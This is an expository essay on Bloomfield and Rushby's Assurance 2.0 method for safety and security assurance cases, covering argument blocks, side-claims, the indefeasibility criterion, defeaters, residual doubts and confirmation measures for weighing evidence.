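# Assurance 2.0: Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging assurance cases

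## How an Assurance 2.0 case is built and when it counts as sound

An assurance case is a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. For a reactor protection system, for example, the developers write the case, and the people who must approve the system review it before it goes into service. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the property is safety. The idea that such a case needs an explicit argument, not just a collection of test reports, dates from the 1970s. In the 1990s practitioners began to organise the argument around claims. Two notations for drawing it, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), are still in use.

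Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from CAE. Bloomfield worked for Britain's nationalised electricity company on how to assess the software proposed for the Sizewell B reactor, and later co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard. Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, helped develop software for proving that programs meet their specifications. Both came to think, as they recall in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), that such proofs were not enough, because someone must also show that the specification is the right one and that the proof tools deserve trust.

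Bloomfield and Rushby set out the method in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which begins by criticizing ordinary practice. Developers tend to treat assurance as a costly extra that follows design. The steps in their arguments are often inductive, so the subclaims strongly support the parent claim but do not guarantee it. Evidence may fit a claim and its negation equally well. Teams improvise theories of testing inside the case, where nobody can review or reuse them separately. A team building a case for its own system is also prone to confirmation bias, which outside reviewers, who mostly arrive late, can only partly correct. Bloomfield and Rushby had also seen assurance cases flounder on newer systems, such as autonomous ones that depend on machine learning. They base this diagnosis on their own experience, not on a survey of existing cases.

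Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is more rigour, which they expect to make cases easier to write. An author who can use any form of argument faces what they call a "bewilderment of choice". Limiting the choice to five forms, each with a fixed standard, makes it clearer what to do next.

### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that longer testing can't replace this argument because it would take too long. US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life is about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of some 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system has run for n hours without failing and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. (A flat prior over the failure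 rate λ gives this figure, because the integral of e^(−2nλ) divided by the integral of e^(−nλ) is one half.) Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about 10⁹ hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

Yet regulators do certify aircraft, and the aircraft are very safe. The explanation that Bloomfield and Rushby give is that assessors do know something else: they have prior confidence, before the statistical tests begin, that the system has few or no critical faults. Let p be the probability an assessor gives to the system's having none, and let f be the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand, such as a flight. The probability of surviving n demands is then

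p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. An assessor with p = 0.9 can therefore be at least 90% confident of failure-free service, however long it lasts.

That is not quite enough, because a regulator who certifies ten types of aircraft at p = 0.9 should expect one of them to have faults. The second term must also contribute to confidence, and its contribution comes from failure-free experience. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Even on the worst possible assumption about f, if p is above 0.9 and the system has already survived more than a tenth of n demands, its chance of surviving all n is well above p. On the first day, assurance need only cover the first few months and the first few aircraft, and the record from that period then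 supports confidence in the next. By this reasoning, about 10⁴ hours of initial testing might be adequate.

The argument now depends on p. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) suggests interpreting p = 0.9 as a frequency: of ten systems that pass the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He concedes that nobody can demonstrate this definitively. His best support is the historical record, in which no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the top level of the aviation guideline DO-178B or its successor DO-178C. (In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, as far as he knows, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong.) But that record is evidence for the aviation guidelines, and an Assurance 2.0 case can use it only where the case follows them closely, as Rushby recommends for the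 most critical systems.

### Blocks and side-claims

The argument in an Assurance 2.0 case looks like a tree. The top claim stands at the root, the evidence at the leaves, and in between are steps that each derive a parent claim from one or more subclaims, with a written justification of why the parent follows. Steps must take one of a few forms, called blocks. The original five are:

- Concretion, which replaces a general claim with a more precise one. "The system is reliable" might become a limit on its probability of failure per demand.
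- Substitution, which exchanges a claim about one property or model of the system for a claim about another. A claim about a specification might give way to a claim about the code that implements it.
- Decomposition, which splits a claim over a list, for example of components, hazards or periods of time.
- Calculation, which works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation, which attaches evidence to the claim it directly supports.

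A typical case starts with concretions just below the top claim, then uses substitutions to get from abstract models to the actual implementation. Decompositions can appear anywhere. By the end of 2025 the list of building blocks had grown to six. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) includes a block for exact defeaters, which brings negation into an argument.

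Most blocks also carry a side-claim, a condition that must hold if the subclaims are to entail the parent. Decomposition shows why. If no component of a program can raise a run-time error, it is reasonable to conclude that the program as a whole will not. But nobody can conclude that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels are safe, its rudder is safe and its wings are safe. Rushby uses this contrast to make the point that some properties carry over from parts to wholes and others do not. The side-claim has to establish that this one does, or that a list of hazards is complete and covers their combinations. In logical terms it is one more premise. With W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the subclaims and C for the parent, the step amounts to

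(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep W apart because conditions of this kind are often where most of the remaining doubt lies.

The manifesto contains a small example. A team has tested some software and wants to claim that its test process was sound. It offers three subclaims:

1. The oracle, meaning whatever decides if a test result is correct, is sound.
2. The test procedure is sound.
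3. The software that the team tested is the software that will actually run.

Each of these subclaims needs evidence or a subargument; version-management records, for example, could support the third. Without the side-claim, the step is inductive, because all three subclaims could be true and the process could still be unsound for a fourth reason, such as a difference between the test hardware and the hardware in service. The side-claim is that the three conditions cover the only threats to the soundness of the process. If the side-claim and the subclaims are all true, the parent claim must be true.

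The side-claim is now probably the hardest of the four statements to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence for it similar to a hazard analysis, and they admit that a serious version would have more than three subclaims. They would also prefer that specialists work out the threats to testing once, as a separate theory that many cases can cite. Until the team has its evidence, it can add a side-claim that something is missing here and leave it unsupported, so that the gap stays visible.

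Evidence enters at the bottom of the tree in two steps. First, an evidence incorporation block delivers a measured claim, which states what the evidence is. For example, it might state that tests based on the requirements achieved MC/DC coverage, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. A substitution block then leads to a useful claim, which states what the evidence shows about the system, in this case that the program contains no unreachable code. This second step has its own conditions, which might include that the team measured coverage on the executable code and not on the source code. Assessors use what philosophers call confirmation measures to help judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim.

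Bloomfield and Rushby use a wartime story in their 2024 paper to show why they want both claims written down. The US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to put extra armour on its planes. Damaged planes had come back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The useful claim concerned survival. The measurements came only from planes that had survived, so the correct measured claim was that the fuselage is the part that can take the most damage, even though its higher figure seemed to favour putting the armour there. Planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, so Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

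### Validity, soundness and deductive steps

Validity, in the basic sense, depends only on how the parts of an argument connect. The argument must form a single tree under one top claim, without circular reasoning, and every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that someone has knowingly accepted. The claim established by one step must also exactly match the claim used in the next. Software can check all this because none of it depends on what the claims mean.

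A valid argument may therefore be worthless. Suppose that the evidence for the oracle in the test example is that it performed well on the previous version of the system, and that the requirements have since changed. The tree is as well connected as before, but the evidence no longer supports the claim. A sound argument must also have true premises or, since nobody can be certain of that, premises that people have very good grounds to believe. Someone has to read the justification for each reasoning step and agree that the subclaims and side-claim entail the parent, and someone has to agree that each piece of evidence is weighty enough. The difference between validity and soundness matters more now that AI systems can draft the documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that such material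 can look coherent with no real human understanding behind it.

(The terms shift a little between papers. In their 2022 report Bloomfield and Rushby also define "full" validity, which requires every step to be deductive and every defeater, or recorded objection, to be resolved or knowingly accepted. Only people can judge if a step is deductive, so full validity is more than a structural check.)

Natural language deductivism treats an argument in ordinary prose as an attempted proof. Unlike in mathematics, the premises are only "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion is no better than they are. According to Rushby, the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, to stress that deductivism misdescribes informal argument, in which weaker kinds of inference are common. Rushby and Bloomfield adopt the label "with pride". They reply that they are setting a standard for assurance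 cases, not describing how people argue in general. In their view, if the subclaims merely suggest the parent claim, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

This seems a fair reply to Govier, since it accepts her description and defends a rule. The either/or is less convincing, because an inference from thousands of successful tests to a reliability figure may be uncertain without being a fallacy or missing a premise that anyone could supply. Assurance 2.0 can accommodate such inferences only by putting the uncertainty in the evidential steps, where support comes in degrees. Rushby tells critics who think real systems are too complex and uncertain for deductive argument that all the uncertainty should be in those steps. Doubt about whether a list of hazards is complete then becomes a question about which method of hazard analysis the team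 used, how diligently the team applied it, and how well it has worked in the past.

Rushby insists that this is not a trick, though it does not reduce anyone's uncertainty. Any inductive step becomes deductive once its author adds a side-claim that the subclaims are enough, and the side-claim in the test example is close to that. Adding the side-claim helps because the team must then produce evidence for it, and reviewers know where to challenge the argument. The rule is also flexible. The manifesto calls for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and a team may record a gap it cannot close as an assumption or a residual doubt.

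A harder objection to deductive safety arguments comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its change in temperature, but not if something rigid encases it or if somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such provisos has no obvious end. Carl Hempel saw this as a real problem for scientific laws, and if he was right, a safety argument that relies on such laws can hardly be deductive either. Rushby treats provisos as he treats hazards. The team states the ones it relies on and gives evidence that they suffice for this particular system. He grants that in the abstract nobody can be sure of having found them all, which leaves open how hard a team has to look.

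### The indefeasibility criterion

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The idea comes from a debate about what knowledge is. Philosophers since Plato had largely taken knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. Rushby explains the problem with an older example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. By bad luck she relied on a stopped clock, and her belief is true only because she happened to look when it showed the right time. Few people would say that she knows the time, even though her belief is true and she has a justification for it.

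One response, the defeasibility theory, sets a stricter standard for justification. Rushby credits it to papers from 1969 to 1974 by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, Peter Klein, and Marshall Swain. Under this theory, a belief is knowledge only if it has no defeaters, which are claims that would leave the belief unjustified if the believer accepted them. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, so she does not know the time.

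This version is too strict. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Unknown to us, his mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom is the thief. Her statement is a defeater for our belief, but a misleading one, and it seems wrong that it should stop us from knowing that Tom stole the book. The theory must therefore require only that there are no *undefeated* defeaters, which appears to lead to a regress of defeaters of defeaters.

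Rushby departs from the philosophers here. He says that only the omniscient know truth, and that badly justified beliefs that happen to be true are no use in assurance. But he keeps indefeasibility as the standard for a well-justified belief. A case meets this standard when there is no new information that would make us withdraw our belief in the case or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any".

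That qualification changes the criterion considerably. In the theory of knowledge, a defeater counts even if nobody has thought of it. The stopped clock defeats Alice's belief although she doesn't suspect that it has stopped, and this is how the theory deals with Gettier's cases. An assessor, however, can judge only the doubts that somebody has raised or could credibly raise. If Alice's belief were the top claim of an assurance case, and neither she nor her reviewers had ever considered that clocks stop, the case would pass. Assessors can therefore apply only a standard for the search for defeaters, and two competent teams might reach different verdicts on the same case. Misleading defeaters are much less trouble in engineering than in philosophy, because if somebody raises the mother's story, the team investigates it, refutes it and keeps the record.

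Bloomfield and Rushby do not describe indefeasibility consistently. In the manifesto, they write that it is lost when there *may* be doubts that nobody knows about, a standard under which no real case could be indefeasible. Their later papers set a usable standard, which is confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

Rushby expects two complaints: that examining every possible defeater would take too much work, and that nobody can anticipate the "unknown unknowns". On the first, he argues that if a case is indefeasible, the team can quickly dismiss most new objections for reasons it has already recorded, so the criterion also helps to exclude nuisance objections. His answer to the second relies on the treatment of side-claims. Some lists, such as the components of a system, can be confirmed complete by inspection. For others, such as hazards, the team explicitly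 claims completeness and defends the claim with evidence about the method. An inductive step allows that there may be other conditions, whereas a deductive step is, in Rushby's words, "where we make our stand" and claim that there are no others.

The criterion is also a stopping rule. Developers and assessors may stop when they are confident that no credible doubt could still change the decision. Without such a rule, a nervous team can go on adding evidence "just in case". But a team can also run out of doubts because its members all think alike, so Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view. He hopes the approach would lead reviewers to reject cases like those for Fukushima, where hazards were assessed inappropriately, and the 737 Max, but he does not rework either case to show that it would.

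Rushby also says that his argument for feasibility holds only if engineers can know and list the situations the system could meet. They can do this at design time for commercial aircraft, partly because designers make conservative choices to keep behaviour predictable. It is much harder for a self-driving car that runs opaque software on a busy freeway. For such systems, Rushby suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system runs, but he leaves the details to future research.

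## How defeaters are raised, investigated and resolved

A case can meet the indefeasibility criterion only if somebody has looked hard for doubts, and confirmation bias makes people less likely to do so. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, illustrate the danger with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a "tickbox" exercise.

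Bloomfield and Rushby guard against confirmation bias by making objections part of the case. They argue that an assurance team should search for defeaters to its argument and log how it dealt with each one, as safety engineers do with hazards to a system. A colleague who raises a defeater is therefore helping to build the case. Later reviewers may find their questions already answered in the log.

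Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, also use defeaters to record judgements of soundness. They treat every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. They prefer this to a checkmark on each step because a defeater records the reason for the objection. However, a step nobody has read looks the same as one that several reviewers have read and accepted.

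### Where defeaters come from

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt it. In the test-process example, a log showing that the oracle passed a wrong result would rebut the claim that the oracle is sound. If the team had validated the oracle against old requirements, that would only undercut the claim, since the oracle might still be sound. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) adds undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence or another premise, but the manifesto counts inadequate evidence as undercutting.

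Side-claims are an obvious place to look for defeaters. If a challenge to one succeeds, the team strengthens the side-claim and its evidence. Some conditions are missing from the case because people relied on them without noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "unknown knowns", a term they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. When a defeater exposes one, the team can often answer it by writing the assumption down and justifying it.

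Another method is to state the counterclaim, the claim's negation, and ask whether the same evidence could have turned up if the counterclaim were true. The manifesto applies this to an analyst who has a report of random tests that imitate the demands a system will meet in service, and who wants to claim that the system's probability of failure on demand is x. The first draft goes from the report to the reliability figure in a single step. A reviewer asks whether the assumptions of statistical testing hold, so the analyst splits the step in two. The first step goes from the report to the measured claim that the system "passed N tests". The second is a substitution from that claim to the reliability figure, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied.

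An unreliable system could also have passed N tests, because almost any system will eventually do so if failures along the way don't count. The analyst therefore changes the measured claim to N successive failure-free demands with no other failures. A system that fails on one demand in a hundred will pass 1,000 tests in about 1,010 attempts, but its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is only about 1 in 23,000. The claim includes "no other failures" because a team could otherwise keep testing until it had a lucky run and report only that run.

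A reviewer raises more defeaters by asking whether the team ran the tests properly and whether the oracle was sound, so the case needs a further part about the test process. If the analyst then models these doubts numerically, someone can raise another defeater by asking whether the experts' probability estimates are valid and repeatable. Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure that these are the only doubts about the model, so they add a placeholder claim for "other doubts". They made the example up, so it can't show how often such questions improve a real case.

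The manifesto also suggests having a different team build a countercase, which is an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. That team has an easier task, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability while a defender must cover them all. But a wholly independent team might structure its argument so differently that its defeaters are irrelevant to the original case, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the team start from the original and treat its claims as sources of defeaters. As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice.

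### From doubt to outcome

A reviewer who suspects that the team in the test-process example has overlooked a threat can attach a doubt to the side-claim that the three listed conditions cover all the threats. The doubt may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone must later investigate it and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater, for example that the test hardware differs from the hardware in service. They record the investigation in a subcase under the defeater, with its own claims and evidence.

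If the subcase shows that the defeater is true, the defeater is *sustained* and the team has to change something. It might add a fourth subclaim, that the two sets of hardware are equivalent for testing purposes, and revise the side-claim to match. If new tests on the right hardware reveal a fault, the system has to change as well. The team can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such comments may be hard to follow later, because the argument they attacked has changed. They suggest adding an explanation, or rewriting the subcase to show why the defeater fails against the revised case.

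The defeater may instead be a false alarm, which the team must *refute*. For example, the reviewer may have relied on a purchase record that lists an older processor board, when somebody had replaced the board before the tests. The team can record the replacement as a second-level defeater against a claim in the reviewer's subcase. A second-level defeater has to introduce a new consideration, because answering not-A with not-not-A only restates the original claim A.

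The team's last option is to *accept* the defeater as a residual doubt, for example if the hardware differs only in a part that the software hardly uses. The team must then justify in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering how likely the problem is and how bad its consequences could be.

### The rules for true, false and unsupported

While defeaters are open, a team needs to know how much of the case they put in question. Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim one of three values (true, false or unsupported) and work upwards from the leaves of the tree:

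- An assumption is true, and a claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A measured claim is true if the evidence is present. If the measured claim and any side-claims are true, the useful claim above it is true when the evidence strongly favours it, false when the evidence strongly contradicts it, and unsupported when the evidence is neutral.
- In the other reasoning steps, the parent claim is true if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.

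A defeater's effect depends on its type. An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to. All others are exploratory and can point to any part of the case, including evidence or the justification for a step.

| Value of the defeater | Claim affected by an exploratory defeater | Claim targeted by an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| False | Same as without the defeater | True |
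| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

In the test-process example, suppose the three subclaims and the side-claim are all true, so the parent claim, that the test process is sound, is also true. The reviewer then adds the doubt about an overlooked threat. The doubt has no subcase yet, so it is unsupported, and it makes the side-claim unsupported whatever evidence the team had given for that claim. The parent claim and every claim above it, up to the top claim, also become unsupported, while the three subclaims remain true.

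If the investigation sustains the defeater, the defeater becomes true but the side-claim stays unsupported, so readers have to check the defeater's own value to tell whether the investigation is unfinished or the main argument needs repair. If the team refutes the defeater, its value becomes false, and the side-claim and the parent claim become true again.

A false subclaim makes its parent unsupported rather than false, because the parent may still be true. Suppose a case argues that if pump A and pump B both work, the reactor core will be cooled. If pump A turns out to be broken, pump B alone may still cool the core. Concluding that the core will not be cooled would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not Q" from "P implies Q" and "not P". The inference would be valid if the subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim, but the software does not interpret claims, so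 it cannot detect when they are equivalent. An author who wants the parent marked false has to use an exact defeater.

The same rule complicates refutation. When the team shows that the reviewer's claim about the processor board is false, the defeater above that claim becomes unsupported rather than false, so it still blocks the side-claim. To make the defeater false, the team must attach an exact defeater directly to it or produce evidence that contradicts it. Bloomfield and Rushby also let a person mark a defeater as addressed, with an explanation, without completing the formal refutation.

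Under these rules, doubt spreads only upwards. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, because if a concretion just below the top claim is wrong, everything beneath it may support the wrong claim. They leave people to decide which parts need revision.

### Why not use an existing logic or notation?

Logicians already have ways of reasoning with exceptions. In a defeasible logic, one can conclude from "birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Argumentation theory, a related field, studies which arguments survive when several attack one another. Bloomfield and Rushby reject both for this task because both aim to draw conclusions while the conflict remains. An emergency doctor has to do that, but when a case has open defeaters, an assurance team wants to know which parts are contested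 so that it can fix them before drawing any conclusion.

Goodenough and colleagues, by contrast, regard assurance arguments as defeasible, since new information can always overturn them. Bloomfield and Rushby also revise a case when new information arrives, so the two views are closer than they seem. But their approach is better suited to approving a system before it enters service, when a team can wait, than to a system already in use, whose operators may have to act while a defeater is still open. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, proposes a way to prioritise defeaters, including those found after deployment, so that a team can deal with the most significant first.

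Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a "dialectic extension" for recording challenges. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it does much the same job as defeaters in Assurance 2.0 but has fewer fixed rules. An author draws a challenge as a special arrow, which can point to a box or to another arrow. Claims are either true or refuted, with no third value for those still in question. The GSN standard leaves experts to judge how far the effects of a successful challenge spread, and practitioners choose which challenges to keep in the finished case. The fixed rules of Assurance 2.0 let software work out which claims are contested, but people still have to decide whether a defeater is relevant and whether its subcase is adequate.

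### Exact defeaters and eliminative argumentation

An exploratory defeater comments on the argument, whereas an exact defeater is a step within it. Suppose an electrician has installed a light and wants to show that it works. In a positive case, the electrician would argue that the bulb, switch and wiring are in order. In a negative case, the electrician would attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim that the light is OK, list the ways the light could be faulty, and try to refute each one.

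This is eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's. They write the inference behind a claim as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Confidence in C grows as the team eliminates the defeaters.

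Advocates of eliminative argumentation think that it counters confirmation bias better than a positive case does. Diemert and colleagues complain that traditional notations give little emphasis to doubt, so people are less likely to question the claims. They illustrate their alternative with a forecast of snow in Vancouver. The forecast could be wrong because there is too little moisture or the air is too warm. A storm over the Pacific should bring enough moisture, unless the wind changes or the storm never arrives. Diemert and colleagues add evidence against these possibilities too, and their diagram labels the remaining doubt about that evidence as residual, so a reader can see what the forecast still depends on. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that others have used eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems.

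Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to establish that a system is safe rather than that it is "not unsafe". Classical logic treats the two as equivalent, but intuitionistic logic, which demands constructive proofs, does not. They have some sympathy with the intuitionistic view, though they think checking every step by that standard would be too onerous. They also concede that their own arguments over hazards do not meet that standard, because such an argument shows only that the team knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. This makes their preference look more like a matter of taste. They do not compare the two approaches on the same system, and they allow either.

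Both approaches raise the question of completeness. If the list of possible faults in the light is incomplete, refuting every fault on it does not show that the light works. Under the three-valued rules, refuting them all leaves the claim "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, because a false subclaim never makes its parent false. The author has to add a claim that a light with none of these faults will work, and that claim needs the same support as the side-claim in the positive case. Diemert and colleagues write that listing doubts merely shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?", which needs its own argument.

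### Residual doubts

Some defeaters will remain after any reasonable effort to eliminate them. For example, a system may withstand two faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. A team can record an assumption that no more than two faults will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an explicit defeater, marked as a residual doubt, because it keeps the concern visible. The rules then treat the defeater as false, so it no longer blocks the case.

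The team must first show that the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades:

- *Significant*: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The team cannot accept it and must eliminate or mitigate it.
- *Minor*: a single doubt falls below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. For example, people may have to review warnings that an automatic code analyser could not settle. Ten might be acceptable, but not 100.
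- *Manageable*: a class of minor doubts is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- *Negligible*: even many doubts of the same kind stay below the threshold. Warnings about programming style may be an example.

Only negligible doubts and manageable minor doubts may remain at the final assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby set no numerical threshold, and for now they rely on experts' best efforts to choose one and to estimate the risks. Estimating the risks is hard for something like the analyser's warnings, because nobody knows what a missed bug might do. Even if each bug appeared very rarely, all of them together might cause failures too often.

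They also give an upper bound on the probability that a claim C is false:

P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

Deductiveness doubts concern gaps in the reasoning, such as the possible third fault. Evidential doubts concern the evidence, such as fallible human review. Interior doubts concern reasoning steps that may not hold in this particular case. If a reviewer thinks a step may be wrong, the team has to investigate the doubt rather than accept it as residual. The bound holds because C can be false only if at least one of these doubts is correct, and adding their probabilities cannot understate the chance of that. But the bound assumes that the team has identified all the residual doubts.

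### Was the search complete?

A case with 200 answered defeaters may still omit an important one. A high count could mean that the team searched thoroughly or that it raised objections it already knew how to answer. Goodenough and colleagues say that a team can never identify all potential defeaters, just as it can never identify all hazards, and can only find as many as is reasonable and practicable.

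Teams have far fewer established methods to cite for finding defeaters than for analysing hazards. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process the search can become superficial, because it depends on reviewers' biases and varying expertise. To address this, it proposes a classification of defeaters drawn from the published literature. The classification could remind a team of familiar problems, but it is less likely to reveal one peculiar to a new system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) finds that practitioners still lack systematic ways to document how they identify, evaluate and resolve defeaters, and warns that this makes it possible to game audits and project false confidence.

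The side-claims, counterclaims and countercases in Assurance 2.0 help a team decide where to look for defeaters, but they don't establish when it has looked enough. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues left the systematic search for defeaters to a separate report, which they said they were preparing but which does not seem to have appeared. In the August 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby still wrote that they were exploring systematic ways to generate defeaters, although that sentence may date from the 2024 version.

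## How evidence is weighed and confidence is calculated

Bloomfield and Rushby use different calculations to weigh evidence and to work out confidence in the top claim. Even after a team has answered every defeater it could find, reviewers have to decide whether each piece of evidence is strong enough for them to accept the claim it supports. If they accept all the evidence and judge the case sound, they may also want to know how confident to be in the top claim, for example to compare the case with a cheaper version.

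### Weighing the evidence

The obvious number to look at is P(C | E), the probability of the useful claim C given the evidence E. But it may be high only because C was already probable before anyone collected the evidence. Confirmation measures correct for this. John Maynard Keynes's measure compares the probability of the claim with and without the evidence:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

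The score is zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. In one example, an expert starts neutral about a claim (0.5) and becomes confident (0.9) on seeing the evidence. With logarithms to base 10, the score is log 1.8, or about 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and would question the expert further. However, if an expert starts at 0.5, the score can't exceed log 2, about 0.30, even if the evidence removes all doubt. A team therefore can't set one pass mark on Keynes's measure for every claim.

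The second measure comes from I. J. Good, who worked on it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

By Bayes' rule, Good's measure equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on C. The neutral expert's odds go from 1 to 9, so the score is about 0.95. For a second expert, whose probability for C rises from 0.9 to 0.99, Good's measure is slightly higher, at 1.04, but Keynes's falls to 0.04. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can rank evidence differently, though they expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. That agreement seems doubtful for claims that were already probable, because Keynes's score is then always small. Their better reason for using several measures is that each makes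 the assessor consider a different question. Good's measure, for example, makes the assessor imagine that the claim is false.

The test oracle from the earlier example shows why this helps. The oracle was validated on the previous version of the system, before the requirements changed slightly. P(C | E) looks high, but an oracle that gets the new requirements wrong could have done just as well in that validation. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, Good's measure is zero. In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby use a related measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two likelihoods by their sum and is also zero here. They conclude that the evidence has no value unless the team knows more about the oracle and the requirements.

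That verdict is slightly harsh. A badly built oracle would probably have made mistakes on the old version too, so the validation does rule out some ways of being unsound. If a sound oracle had a 95% chance of passing the validation and an unsound one had an 80% chance, Good's measure would be about 0.07. The evidence would have some weight, but far too little to justify accepting the claim.

A high P(C | E) can also hide weak evidence in a more realistic setting. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report uses invented probabilities to model a test campaign with a Bayesian network, which records how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Once the software passes its tests, the model gives a 99.49% probability that it is correct. But the model's assumptions made it 98.5% likely to be correct before any testing. Incorrect software would pass about 33% of the time, so Good's measure is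 only 0.47. If the team tests only when it has high confidence that the specification is testable, incorrect software's chance of passing falls to about 13% and Good's measure rises to 0.87, while P(C | E) rises only to 99.85%.

The same reasoning helps a team choose what evidence to collect next. If E₁ is already in hand, a second item E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

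This factor is largest when E₂ would be unlikely after E₁ unless the claim were true. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little confidence. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, is more likely to add confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't require numbers at this stage. Reviewers can estimate the probabilities as "low", "medium" or "high", and no score should be a rigid criterion. Some sceptics doubt that people can judge probabilities at all. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people are naturally good at weighing evidence, and cite a standard experiment about a disease that affects 1% of a population. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. The chance that somebody who tests positive has the disease is about 9%, but people's average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that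 people instead judge how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, and a positive result does make the disease about nine times as likely. If so, people may cope well with confirmation measures, but the confidence calculation requires assessors to estimate exactly the kind of probability that people got wrong in the experiment.

### Why soundness comes first

Soundness is a yes-or-no verdict. If a team replaces its tests with less demanding ones and reviewers still accept the evidence, the case remains sound, although everyone should be less confident in it. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a less critical system, and a numerical measure of confidence would help the team decide. The calculation starts with P(C | E) for each useful claim, this time as a numerical estimate, and works up the tree to the top claim.

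In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They altered the proposers' own examples and looked for implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby write that all 12 methods failed, but Graydon and Holloway report counterexamples for nine. Two of the others came without a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't lend itself to alteration.

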